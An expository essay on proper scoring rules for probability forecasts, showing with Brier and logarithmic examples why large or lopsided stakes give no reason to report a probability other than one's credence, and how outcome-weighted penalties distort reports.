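# Why high or lopsided stakes should not change a properly scored probability forecast

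## Credences, reports, stakes and scores

A probability forecast is a number between 0% and 100% that a person assigns to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 5% probability of happening in the next ten years but is tempted to report 20% "to be safe". If the catastrophe happens, a forecast of 5% will look terrible. If it doesn't, few people will hold an overestimate against them. The higher number might also lead someone to prepare.

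The size of the catastrophe could affect what the forecaster believes, what they report, and what anyone does about it. It plainly should affect what people do. It is less obvious whether it also gives the forecaster a reason to report something other than what they believe. That depends on what the forecaster stands to gain or lose by the number they report.

### Belief, report and action

A forecaster's *credence*, written p, is the probability they believe the event has, given all their evidence. Bayesian epistemology, which studies belief with the tools of probability theory, has a standard account of how credences move: a person starts with some probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of the population has, and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive for people who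 have it than for people who don't. Someone who tests positive, and knows nothing else, should move from 0.1% to about 1%. The calculation uses the incidence of the disease and the reliability of the test, and it would come out the same for a fatal disease as for a mild rash. (Some philosophers think stakes can bear on rational belief in other ways, which is a separate dispute.)

The *report*, written r, is the probability the forecaster states, which may differ from their credence p. *Shading* means deliberately reporting a probability above or below one's credence. A forecaster who believes 5% and says 20% is shading upwards. If new evidence raises their credence to 20% and they then say 20%, they are not shading.

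The *stakes* are how much better or worse things are if the event happens than if it does not, leaving aside any score for the forecast. The stakes of a catastrophe are high. They are usually also lopsided, meaning that failing to prepare for a catastrophe that happens is far worse than preparing for one that doesn't.

Stakes affect a decision through the *action threshold*, the probability above which a given precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 10. A person who gives the event probability p expects to lose 10p without the precaution and loses 1 for certain with it, so the precaution is worth taking when p is above 10%. At a credence of 5%, the expected loss is only 0.5, and the precaution isn't worth taking. If the loss is 100 instead, the threshold falls to 1%, and a credence of 5% easily justifies the same precaution. The higher stakes change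 the right decision, but the probability is still 5%. Statisticians call this threshold the cost-loss ratio, and Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use it to characterise any choice between two actions.

Suppose the listener in the first case (threshold 10%) hears "20%" and takes it at face value. They pay 1 for a precaution that, by the forecaster's credence, averts an expected loss of 0.5. A listener with a threshold of 1% would have acted on the honest report of 5% anyway. More generally, raising the report from 5% to 20% changes decisions only for listeners whose thresholds lie between the two figures. By the forecaster's credence, it changes those decisions for the worse, at least if the listeners have counted their costs and losses correctly.

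### How scoring rules work

A *scoring rule* is a formula that rewards or penalises a report once it is known whether the event happened. Authors differ on the sign. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, while Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, a recent review, treat them as penalties and note that most newer work does the same. Scores here are penalties, so lower is better. Write S(r, 1) for the penalty on a report of r if the event happens and S(r, 0) for the penalty if it does not. A forecaster with credence p doesn't know which of the two they will pay, but they can work out the *expected score*, which is the average of the two weighted by how likely they think each outcome is:

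$$p \cdot S(r,1) + (1-p) \cdot S(r,0)$$

The credence p supplies the weights, and the report r is what the forecaster gets to choose. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, whatever p is, this expected penalty is lowest at r = p and at no other report. (A rule that is merely proper allows ties, so that some other report might do equally well.)

A scoring rule can easily fail this test. The obvious penalty is the distance between the report r and the outcome, which is 1 − r if the event happens and r if it doesn't. A forecaster with a credence of 5% then expects a penalty of 0.05(1 − r) + 0.95r, or 0.05 + 0.9r, and does best by reporting zero, which denies that the catastrophe could happen. Zhang and Ding show the same flaw above 50% in *Scoring Rules*, where a person who thinks snow has a 60% chance does best under such a rule by announcing 100%. So a sensible-looking score can give forecasters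 a reason to misreport even when nothing else is at stake.

Two strictly proper rules are in wide use. The Brier penalty, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau put forward in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), is the square of that same distance:

$$S(r,1) = (1-r)^2, \qquad S(r,0) = r^2$$

The logarithmic penalty goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992). It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

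$$S(r,1) = -\ln r, \qquad S(r,0) = -\ln(1-r)$$

For the honest report of 5% and the shaded report of 20% the penalties are:

| Report | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 2.996 | 0.051 |
| 20% | 0.6400 | 0.0400 | 1.609 | 0.223 |

A forecaster whose credence is 5% should expect a worse score from reporting 20% than from reporting 5%. Shading the report upward is tempting because, as the columns for the event happening show, the 20% report scores better under both rules if the catastrophe comes. But the forecaster thinks the other outcome is nineteen times as likely, and there the 20% report scores worse. Under the Brier rule, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475 for the honest report and 0.07 for the shaded one. Under the logarithmic rule, the figures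 are about 0.199 and 0.292, and neither rule's calculation includes the harm the catastrophe would do.

The expected score here is the one that follows from the forecaster's own beliefs. Proper scoring has two consequences that are easy to confuse, and *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives each its own exercise. The exercise on accuracy shows that, of two people who forecast a long series of similar events, the one whose probability is right will end up with the better score. The exercise on honesty shows that a person who believes one probability and publishes another should expect, by their own beliefs, to score worse. Only the result about honesty bears on shading, and it holds even if the forecaster's 5% is badly mistaken.

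The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most for very small probabilities, as Zhang and Ding point out. If the catastrophe happens, the Brier penalty is almost the same for a forecast of 1% (0.980) as for one of 0.1% (0.998). The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and the penalty for a forecast of exactly zero is infinite. One way to understand this difference is through a 1989 result by Mark Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery set out. He showed that one can build proper scores for yes-or-no events by imagining many decision-makers who all act on the report, each with a different action threshold, and adding up the losses they could have avoided. The Brier penalty weights every threshold equally, while the logarithmic penalty weights a threshold q by 1/(q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. That may be a good reason for someone who cares about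 rare disasters to prefer the logarithmic rule, but it isn't a reason to shade a forecast under either rule.

### Where the rules came from

Brier was concerned that weather forecasters knew how their superiors would grade them and often found it easier to work out which forecast would grade well than to work out the weather. He called forecasting for the grade "playing the system". Norton (2017), in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, recounts an example that Brier published with a co-author the following year. A forecaster must give tomorrow's temperature as a single number. If the grade counts exact hits, the best answer is the most probable temperature. If it averages the absolute errors, the best answer is the median, and if it uses squared errors, the mean. The same opinion about the weather can therefore lead the forecaster to report different numbers under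 different grading rules.

Brier's remedy was to have forecasters state probabilities and to score those probabilities by squared error. His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the penalties in the table above. In his worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart and gave 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and one who gave 20% every time would have scored 0.44. The best constant forecast is the observed frequency of rain, which here is 30%.

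That result, as Norton stresses, is about frequencies in a run of similar occasions, and catastrophes don't come in such runs. In the 1950s and 1960s, other writers made the idea usable for single events by keeping the algebra and replacing Brier's observed frequency with the forecaster's credence. Good had already suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates, and connected it with information theory, in a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951.

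Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of propriety in its modern form to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the situation he had had in mind. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he assigned and the weather that followed, and "the first problem is to motivate the weatherman" to reveal what he actually thinks. Propriety is the requirement that the payment formula do this. To get the weatherman to also put the right amount of effort into his forecast, McCarthy proposed selling him the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather.

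The statistician Leonard Savage's 1971 paper is the classic treatment of the subject. Sono's Japanese commentary, *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について* (2006), quotes at length from the paper's last section, which deals with practice. Savage showed that every proper scoring rule is equivalent to a share in a real or imaginary business whose decisions follow the forecaster's announced probabilities. A forecaster with such a share has no incentive to announce a false probability, because its decisions would then serve beliefs the forecaster doesn't hold. Savage also noted that a client who discovers that an expert leans towards pessimism starts to discount the expert's figures. If the expert comes to suspect this, Savage wrote, "you and he may well be on the escalator to perdition".

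Proper scoring rules have since spread well beyond meteorology. Waghmare and Ziegel mention two public forecasting sites that use them, Good Judgment Open with the Brier score and Metaculus with the logarithmic score.

### The claim and its limits

With these terms the claim about stakes can be put exactly. Suppose that:

- the forecaster has a single credence p in the event;
- they will pay a strictly proper penalty on their report r;
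- they want their expected penalty to be as low as possible, and a unit of penalty matters to them equally whether or not the event happens;
- the report affects neither the event nor anything else they care about, apart from the penalty.

Then r = p is the best report by the forecaster's own estimate, and every other report is worse, however large or lopsided the stakes. As the next section proves, the event does the same harm whatever the forecaster reports, so that harm gives no reason to prefer one report over another.

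All four conditions can fail, and when some of them do, shading is the better policy for the forecaster. A sponsor might multiply the penalty whenever the catastrophe happens. The forecaster might need money more after a catastrophe than before. They might have no single credence, only a range such as 1% to 20%. Or they might care what listeners do with the number. The report can even determine whether there is a score. In an example from Savage, an oil company asks a geologist about a site and drills only if the answer is encouraging, so a discouraging forecast is never checked against the outcome.

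Even when all the conditions hold, stakes still count fully in decisions under this claim. A forecaster can correctly say that a risk is 5% and that 5% is far too high to ignore. So can someone who publishes an estimate of the risk from advanced AI. Stating the harm separately from the probability lets listeners who disagree about the size of the harm substitute their own figure. If they hear only "20%", they can't tell how much of the number comes from alarm rather than evidence.

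A proper score removes only one reason for misreporting, the hope of a better score, so forecasters may still be dishonest for other reasons. Savage noticed that a professional wants to "appear worthy, as opposed to simply being worthy, of retention and promotion", and he thought this complicated every use of proper scoring with paid experts. A forecaster who says 20% because 5% would look terrible if the event happened has this kind of motive.

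## Why the best report equals the credence under any proper score

A forecaster who believes p and reports r expects a Brier penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2$$

They can't choose p, only r. The slope of this expression with respect to r is −2p(1 − r) + 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(r − p). So the expected penalty falls as the report rises towards the credence and climbs again once the report has passed it, and the lowest point is r = p. Multiplying out the same expression shows how much any other report costs:

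$$p(1-p) + (r-p)^2$$

The first term is the penalty the forecaster expects even when honest, because they don't know whether the event will happen. At a credence of 5%, it is 0.0475. The second term is the extra expected penalty for reporting a number other than their credence. For a forecaster who believes 5% and reports 20%, it is 0.15², or 0.0225.

### Adding the stakes

The harm from the catastrophe appears nowhere in this calculation, so one might suspect that the result depends on leaving it out. Let L be the loss if the catastrophe happens, in the same units as the penalty, whether it falls on the forecaster or on people they care about. For any scoring rule S, the total the forecaster now expects to lose is

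$$p\,[S(r,1) + L] + (1-p)\,S(r,0) = \big[\,p\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0)\,\big] + pL$$

The new term pL can be enormous, but it does not depend on r. If L is a million, the forecaster with a credence of 5% expects to lose 50,000.0475 after honestly reporting 5% and 50,000.07 after reporting 20%. The difference is still 0.0225.

If the catastrophe happens, the honest forecaster's Brier penalty is 0.2625 higher than that of a forecaster who said 20%. But the gap would be the same after a trivial event, and both forecasters have lost the million. A larger loss would hurt them both more, but it wouldn't increase the advantage of having reported 20%.

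The same cancellation occurs when the event is welcome (L is negative) and when each outcome brings its own gain or loss. Philip Dawid's *The geometry of proper scoring rules* (2007) states the general result that adding to a score any amount that depends only on the outcome changes neither the best report nor the extra penalty for any other report. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, likewise note that a proper rule stays proper if the sponsor adds one constant to the payment when the event happens and a different constant when it doesn't.

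People who design forecasting contests use this fact. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a payment scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak that gives each forecaster their own score minus the average score of everyone else. The subtraction can greatly change a forecaster's income without changing which report is best for them, because their own report doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

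### Every proper rule at once

The result doesn't depend on the squares in the Brier penalty. For a fixed report r, the expected penalty p·S(r,1) + (1 − p)·S(r,0) is a straight line in the credence p, running from S(r,0) at p = 0 to S(r,1) at p = 1. Under the Brier rule, the line for a report of 20% starts at 0.04 and ends at 0.64. Choosing a report means choosing a line, and the forecaster's expected penalty is that line's height at their own credence. At a credence of 5%, the height is 0.07 for the 20% report and 0.0475 for the 5% report.

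Let H(p) be the penalty that an honest forecaster with credence p expects. Under the Brier rule, H(p) = p(1 − p), an arch that rises from zero at 0% to 0.25 at 50% and falls back to zero at 100%. The line for each report r is tangent to this arch at p = r and lies above it everywhere else.

This picture also works in reverse, as a recipe for making proper rules. Take any strictly concave curve H, meaning one that bends downwards throughout. Draw its tangent at r, and let the two penalties be the heights at which the tangent meets the right and left edges of the graph:

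$$S(r,1) = H(r) + (1-r)H'(r), \qquad S(r,0) = H(r) - rH'(r)$$

A forecaster with credence p then expects a penalty of H(r) + (p − r)H′(r), which is the height at p of the tangent to H at r. The tangent to a strictly concave curve lies above the curve except at the point of contact. The expected penalty therefore equals H(p) when r = p and is greater for every other report, so the best report is p. With H(p) = p(1 − p), the recipe gives the two Brier penalties. With Shannon's entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), it gives the logarithmic penalties −ln r and −ln(1 − r).

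The proof covers "any proper score" only if every proper rule comes from some curve of this kind. Savage showed in 1971 that they all do. This is because the best expected penalty at each credence is the lowest of a collection of straight lines, and the lower edge of any such collection is concave. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version that allows for curves with corners and for infinite penalties on reports of exactly 0% or 100%. (They treat scores as rewards, so their curve is the mirror image, which is convex.) *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (2026) gives another form that covers all proper rules for a yes-or-no event, without assuming that the penalties vary smoothly or even continuously.

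Neyman thinks Savage's picture is perhaps the best way to understand proper scoring in general. It also makes it easy to see why the stakes are irrelevant. Adding pL to every expected penalty tilts the arch and its tangents together, so each tangent still touches the arch at the same credence.

### The four premises

Besides a strictly proper rule, the proof uses the conditions listed earlier. Here they are as four numbered premises, each with the step that needs it:

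1. The forecaster values the score linearly, so that a penalty of 0.2 is exactly twice as bad as one of 0.1. This is why the proof can average the penalties themselves.
2. A unit of penalty is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. If it weren't, the two halves of the average would need different multipliers.
3. The report affects neither the event nor the stakes. If it did, p or L would change with r, and the term pL would no longer drop out.
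4. The forecaster has one credence. Without a single p there is no single expected penalty to minimise.

Premise 2 requires that losing another 0.1 of score matter as much to the forecaster if the catastrophe happens as if it doesn't. A forecaster can satisfy this premise while thinking the catastrophe a million times worse than any penalty. A sponsor who multiplies the penalty by an outcome weight when the event happens creates the same problem as a forecaster who cares more or less about score in that outcome.

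Premise 1 fails in many ordinary forecasting contests, because most of them reward the people with the top scores instead of paying everyone according to their score. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening and one who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she instead reports something above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. The scoring rule is still proper, but she wants the prize, and her chance of winning isn't a linear function of her score. This gives her a reason to misreport regardless of how much the event matters. The winner of a 2017 contest on US college basketball told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games,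 then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Risk aversion also violates premise 1, but *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) restores honest reporting when the degree of risk aversion is known by applying Savage's construction to the utility of the payments.

### What shading costs

The gap between the tangent and the arch is the price of misreporting. For the logarithmic rule it is

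$$p \ln\frac{p}{r} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-r}$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, information theory's usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a forecaster whose credence is 5%, the extra expected penalties are:

| Report | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |
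| 10% | 0.0025 | 0.017 |
| 20% | 0.0225 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.2025 | 0.495 |

For a forecaster whose credence is 5%, reporting 20% instead of 5% raises the expected penalty by about 47% under either rule. The two columns are in different units, so the fourfold difference between them does not mean that the logarithmic rule is four times as strict about a report of 20%.

The incentive to be honest is very weak for reports close to the forecaster's credence. If the credence is 5%, reporting 6% barely worsens the expected score, because a tangent stays close to a smooth curve near the point where they touch. So a forecaster with even a slight reason from outside the score to go higher will usually gain by reporting a little more than their credence.

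The expected score lost by misreporting can also depend on the direction of the misreport. Under the Brier rule, reporting 20% with a credence of 5% loses as much as reporting 5% with a credence of 20%. Under the logarithmic rule, the first loses 0.094 and the second 0.140, so understating the risk loses more. Savage proved that if swapping the report r and the credence p never changes the expected loss, that loss must be proportional to (r − p)².

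### Scores as sums of decisions

Stakes are a legitimate consideration when choosing a scoring rule. This is clearest when the rule is built from decisions that someone might base on the forecast.

In the earlier example, a precaution costs 1 and averts a loss of 10, and the listener takes it only if the report is above 10%. If they skip it and the event happens, they lose 10 when they could have lost 1, an avoidable loss of 9. If they take it and the event doesn't happen, they waste 1. Dividing both avoidable losses by the 10 at stake gives 0.9 and 0.1. For a general threshold q, the scaled avoidable loss is 1 − q when the report is at or below q and the event happens, and q when the report is above q and the event doesn't happen.

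If this avoidable loss is the forecaster's penalty, a forecaster with credence p expects to lose p(1 − q) from any report at or below the threshold q and (1 − p)q from any report above it. The second is smaller exactly when p is greater than q, so reporting p minimizes the expected penalty wherever the threshold is. Any other report on the same side of the threshold does equally well, so a scoring rule based on a single threshold is proper but not strictly proper.

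Schervish's paper, *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989), adds such losses up over all thresholds. Give each threshold q a weight m(q), which can be anything from zero upwards, and the penalties become

$$S(r,1) = \int_r^1 (1-q)\,m(q)\,dq, \qquad S(r,0) = \int_0^r q\,m(q)\,dq$$

An honest report minimises every component, so it minimises the weighted sum whatever the weights are. If every interval of thresholds has some weight, any other report falls on the wrong side of some weighted thresholds, so the rule is strictly proper. Apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule is a weighted sum of this kind.

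The weights already mentioned for the two standard rules can now be checked. A constant weight of 2 gives

$$\int_r^1 2(1-q)\,dq = (1-r)^2, \qquad \int_0^r 2q\,dq = r^2$$

which are the Brier penalties. The weight 1/(q(1 − q)) cancels one factor in each integral and leaves the logarithmic penalties:

$$\int_r^1 \frac{dq}{q} = -\ln r, \qquad \int_0^r \frac{dq}{1-q} = -\ln(1-r)$$

This also explains the extra expected penalty for shading a report, which is a weighted total of the losses from the bad decisions the shaded report would cause, judged by the forecaster's own credence. Raising a report from a credence of 5% to 20% changes only the decisions with thresholds between those figures, and each change adds an expected loss of (1 − p)q − p(1 − q) = q − p. Adding up q − 0.05 over those thresholds gives 0.0225 with the Brier weights and 0.094 with the logarithmic ones.

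The stakes belong in the weights. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight m(q) as the chance of facing a decision with threshold q, multiplied by the average stakes of such decisions. A person who expects to make high-stakes decisions at thresholds of around 1% should put a lot of weight there, so that the score penalizes errors in that region severely. Levinstein's example is whether his house will burn down in the next year. Credences of 1% and 0.01% lead to very different choices of insurance, so his weights near zero should look roughly like those of the logarithmic score. For rain tomorrow, nothing he does depends on whether his credence is above or below 5%, so the weight belongs in the middle.

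He also thinks the logarithmic rule goes too far in the fire case, since none of his decisions would depend on the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes a stronger objection from the economist Reinhard Selten, who complained that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to give zero probability to something extremely improbable that then happens. In the paper's data on four services that forecast solar flares a day ahead in 2016 and 2017, the Korean service came third on the Brier score but last on the logarithmic score. Its average logarithmic penalty was infinite, which can only happen if a forecaster rules out something that then occurs. Anyone who thinks tiny probabilities of catastrophe deserve this much care will see the infinite penalty as an advantage.

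Proper scoring rules that weight errors differently can rank the same forecasters differently. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had answered the same 21 questions about world events. The person who ranked third under the Brier score ranked last under the logarithmic score, and the rank correlation between the two orderings was only 0.15, though they acknowledge that ten people is a small sample. Under either rule, each person would still have expected to do best by reporting their own credence, so the choice of rule gave them no reason to change their answers.

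Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that the choice of weights sometimes doesn't matter. If one forecaster has a lower average loss than another at every threshold, that forecaster also has the better score under every proper rule, because each rule is a weighted sum of those losses. The US service's solar flare forecasts beat the Korean ones in this way, so a user could prefer the US forecasts without deciding which errors are worst.

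The choice of rule also affects how hard a forecaster will work. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) models an expert who can pay to refine an estimate before reporting it. All proper rules reward the expert for reporting their actual estimate, but some reward refining it much more than others. Suppose our forecaster, at 5%, could do some research that is equally likely to move them to 0% or to 10%. This would cut their expected penalty by about 5% under the Brier rule (from 0.0475 to 0.045) and by about 18% under the logarithmic rule (from 0.199 to 0.163). A sponsor who fears a catastrophe therefore has a good reason to choose a rule that puts more weight on low thresholds, since it rewards the forecaster more for researching small risks. That reason applies before the forecaster reports anything, and it doesn't justify reporting a higher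 number.

### Lopsided rules that stay proper

The Brier rule gives the same penalty to a report of 0% before an event that happens as to a report of 100% before one that doesn't. This may seem perverse to someone who thinks that missing a catastrophe is far worse than a false alarm, but they can build that judgement into the score without giving anyone a reason to report anything other than their credence.

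Merkle and Steyvers use a family of weights, due to Buja and colleagues, of the form

$$m(q) = q^{\alpha-1}(1-q)^{\beta-1}$$

Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier rule (up to a constant factor), and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic rule. When α and β differ, the rule is lopsided. With α = 1 and β = 3 the weight is (1 − q)², which is largest at low thresholds. Multiplying by 12 to get round numbers, the penalties are

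$$S(r,1) = 3(1-r)^4, \qquad S(r,0) = 6r^2 - 8r^3 + 3r^4$$

The maximum penalty is now 3 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. A forecaster whose credence is 5% still does best by reporting 5%, which has an expected penalty of 0.135, compared with 0.145 for reporting 1% and 0.233 for reporting 20%.

A threefold penalty for misses doesn't pull the report upwards, because the construction adjusts both penalties together. Extra weight on a threshold q increases the penalty for misses when the report is below q and the penalty for false alarms when the report is above q. These increases balance for a forecaster whose credence is exactly q, so a forecaster with a lower credence still expects a better score from reporting below q.

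According to *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules*, almost any penalty for the case where the event happens can be one of the two penalties in a proper rule, provided that it never rises as the report rises. A sponsor can therefore make the penalty for a missed catastrophe as steep as they like, but to keep the rule proper they must then use the false-alarm penalty that the first one determines, up to a constant. The usual mistake is to multiply the first penalty and leave the second unchanged.

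The best-known lopsided rules are in Robert Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994). Winkler objected that the rules in common use are all symmetric around 50%, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects their worst score. Under the Brier rule, such a forecaster averages 0.25 on events with a probability of 50% and 0.0475 on events with a probability of 5%. Forecasters of rare events therefore get good scores just because the events are rare, so one can't sensibly compare scores across situations. Meteorologists often deal with this by using skill scores, which measure a forecaster's improvement over some reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. Winkler instead developed a family of asymmetric proper rules and applied a quadratic one to a large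 set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

A quadratic rule of this kind can move the point of worst expected score from 50% to a baseline c, such as the historical frequency of the event. Thresholds below c get a weight of 2/c², and thresholds above it get 2/(1 − c)². Subtracting a constant from the penalty in each outcome then gives the baseline report a score of zero either way and a perfect report a reward of 1. With a baseline of 10%, someone who reports 5% pays a penalty of 9.25 if the event happens and receives a reward of 0.75 if it doesn't. Despite these very lopsided numbers, a forecaster with a credence of 5% expects an average reward of 0.25 for reporting 5%, zero for reporting either 0% or 10%, and a penalty of about 0.025 for reporting 20%.

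### When the forecast comes from a model that may be wrong

Under a proper score, the honest report does best in expectation, but propriety doesn't determine which of two wrong reports does better. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) examines forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for a quantity, such as the number of Covid-19 deaths in a US state in a given week. It compares forecasts that are too wide by some factor with forecasts that are too narrow by the same factor. When the true distribution is a bell curve, the logarithmic score penalizes the narrow forecast more. The continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier penalties for "the value will be at most x" over every x, penalizes the wide one more.

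The choice of proper score affected how ten leading Covid-19 forecasters ranked. The four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under the logarithmic score than under the continuous ranked probability score, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places lower.

Buchweitz and colleagues then ask whether a forecaster can exploit this. Suppose the forecaster has learned from past data exactly how some quantity used to vary, but suspects that conditions have since shifted, with the spread as likely to have grown by any given factor as to have shrunk by it. The forecaster should usually not report the learned distribution. For example, take an exponential distribution, a common model of waiting times, whose mean was 1 and has either doubled or halved, with equal chances. By the paper's theorem for the logarithmic score, the best exponential distribution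 to report has a mean of 1.25. Buchweitz and colleagues conclude that proper scores formally guarantee honest forecasting only when the forecaster knows the true distribution for certain, which is rare.

This qualification is valid, but it is narrower than that conclusion suggests. The forecaster in the example believes an even mixture of two distributions, with means of 2 and 0.5, rather than the old distribution. The mean of that mixture is 1.25. Buchweitz and colleagues note that reporting the full mixture would have the lowest expected penalty. The exponential with a mean of 1.25 is the best substitute only for someone who has to report an exponential. So this "hedge" brings the report closer to what the forecaster believes. Its direction also doesn't depend on how harmful the outcomes are. For the exponential distribution, the better report is wider than the old one under the continuous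 ranked probability score and narrower under the quadratic score.

The restriction disappears for a single yes-or-no event, because one number can express any credence. Suppose a model gives the catastrophe a 5% probability, and the forecaster thinks a better model would be equally likely to give 2.5% or 10%. The expected penalty for any report is linear in the event's probability, so only the average of the two figures, 6.25%, matters. That average is the forecaster's credence and the best report under every strictly proper rule. The forecaster would also move from 5% to 6.25% if the event were harmless, so the move isn't shading.

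The qualification matters most for forecasts that nobody quite believes. Buchweitz and colleagues say that the forecasts people submit in practice are rarely their full subjective probabilities. Many come directly from a model, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that reporting a model's number is the best policy. For such forecasts, the choice between proper rules matters. This fits Savage's remark, quoted in Machete (2011), that an ideal forecaster would be honest under any strictly proper rule, so any reason to prefer one rule to another has to come from the ways in which actual forecasters fall short of the ideal. For example, a forecaster may have no idea how likely the model is to be wrong, or in which direction. Such a forecaster can't supply the weights needed for the averaging that produced 6.25%, and so doesn't satisfy premise 4.

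## Penalties that do shift the report

A sponsor who worries that forecasters will miss a catastrophe might announce that scores will be multiplied by ten if the catastrophe happens. This gives forecasters a reason to report a higher probability than they believe.

Let w be the *outcome weight*, the factor by which the score counts more (or less) if the event happens than if it doesn't. If the underlying rule S is strictly proper, a forecaster with credence p now expects a penalty of

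$$wp\,S(r,1) + (1-p)\,S(r,0)$$

The two multipliers, wp and 1 − p, no longer add up to 1. Dividing the whole expression by their sum fixes that and leaves the best report where it was, since the sum doesn't depend on r. The result is the penalty that someone with a credence of wp/(wp + 1 − p) would expect under the unweighted rule. That person would do best by reporting their credence, so the best report under the weighted rule is

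$$r^* = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}$$

The weight multiplies the odds. A credence of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and a weight of 10 turns that into 10 to 19, or about 34%.

| Credence | Best report, w = 2 | Best report, w = 10 | Best report, w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 96% |

If w were 4.75, the forecaster who believes 5% and is tempted to say 20% would minimize the expected penalty by saying 20%. The formula holds for every strictly proper rule because its derivation doesn't depend on the shape of S. The extra expected penalty for reporting honestly does depend on the rule. Under the Brier rule with w = 10, a forecaster who believes 5% expects a penalty of 0.454 for reporting 5% and 0.328 for reporting 34%.

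Even with the weight, the harm L does not affect the best report. If the catastrophe became a thousand times worse and the sponsor kept w at 10, the best report would stay at 34%.

A listener who knows w can work backwards from 34% to 5%. A listener who doesn't know it will act on a number nearly seven times too high. The sponsor can avoid the problem by doing the shading for the forecaster: take the report r, convert it to r* with the formula, and apply the weighted penalty to r*. A forecaster who believes 5% wants the converted number to be 34%, and gets that by saying 5%. With the Brier rule and w = 10, the penalties become

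$$S(r,1) = \frac{10(1-r)^2}{(1+9r)^2}, \qquad S(r,0) = \frac{100r^2}{(1+9r)^2}$$

The worst possible miss carries a penalty of 10 and the worst false alarm carries a penalty of 1, which is the ratio the sponsor wanted. The rule is also strictly proper.

The same thing happens when the forecast covers a range of outcomes, such as tomorrow's rainfall. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. The forecaster then gets the best expected score by multiplying their real distribution by the weight and rescaling it so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a sponsor doubles the score on days with more than 50 mm of rain, a forecaster who believes the chance of such a day is 10% does best to report 2 × 0.1 / (2 × 0.1 + 0.9), or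 18%. Gneiting and Ranjan's method stays proper because it puts the weights on thresholds, which the sponsor fixes before anyone knows the outcome.

The problem also arises, without any dishonesty, when people fit statistical models, because they choose the model that minimises some penalty. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) warns that weighting the penalty by the observed wind speed favours forecasts that depart from the true distribution by an amount that the weights determine.

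### Judging forecasters only after disasters

An evaluator who looks at forecasts only after a catastrophe gives the other outcome a weight of zero. The expected penalty is then p·S(r,1), so anyone who gives the event any chance minimizes it by reporting 100%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) named this problem, in which always predicting calamity is a good strategy and skilled forecasters look bad.

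One of their examples is the trial of a group of seismologists for failing to warn the public before the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In October 2012 a court found six scientists and a government official guilty of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in November 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence of two years for the official. A seismologist who watched this case could reasonably conclude that a false alarm is much safer for the forecaster than a miss.

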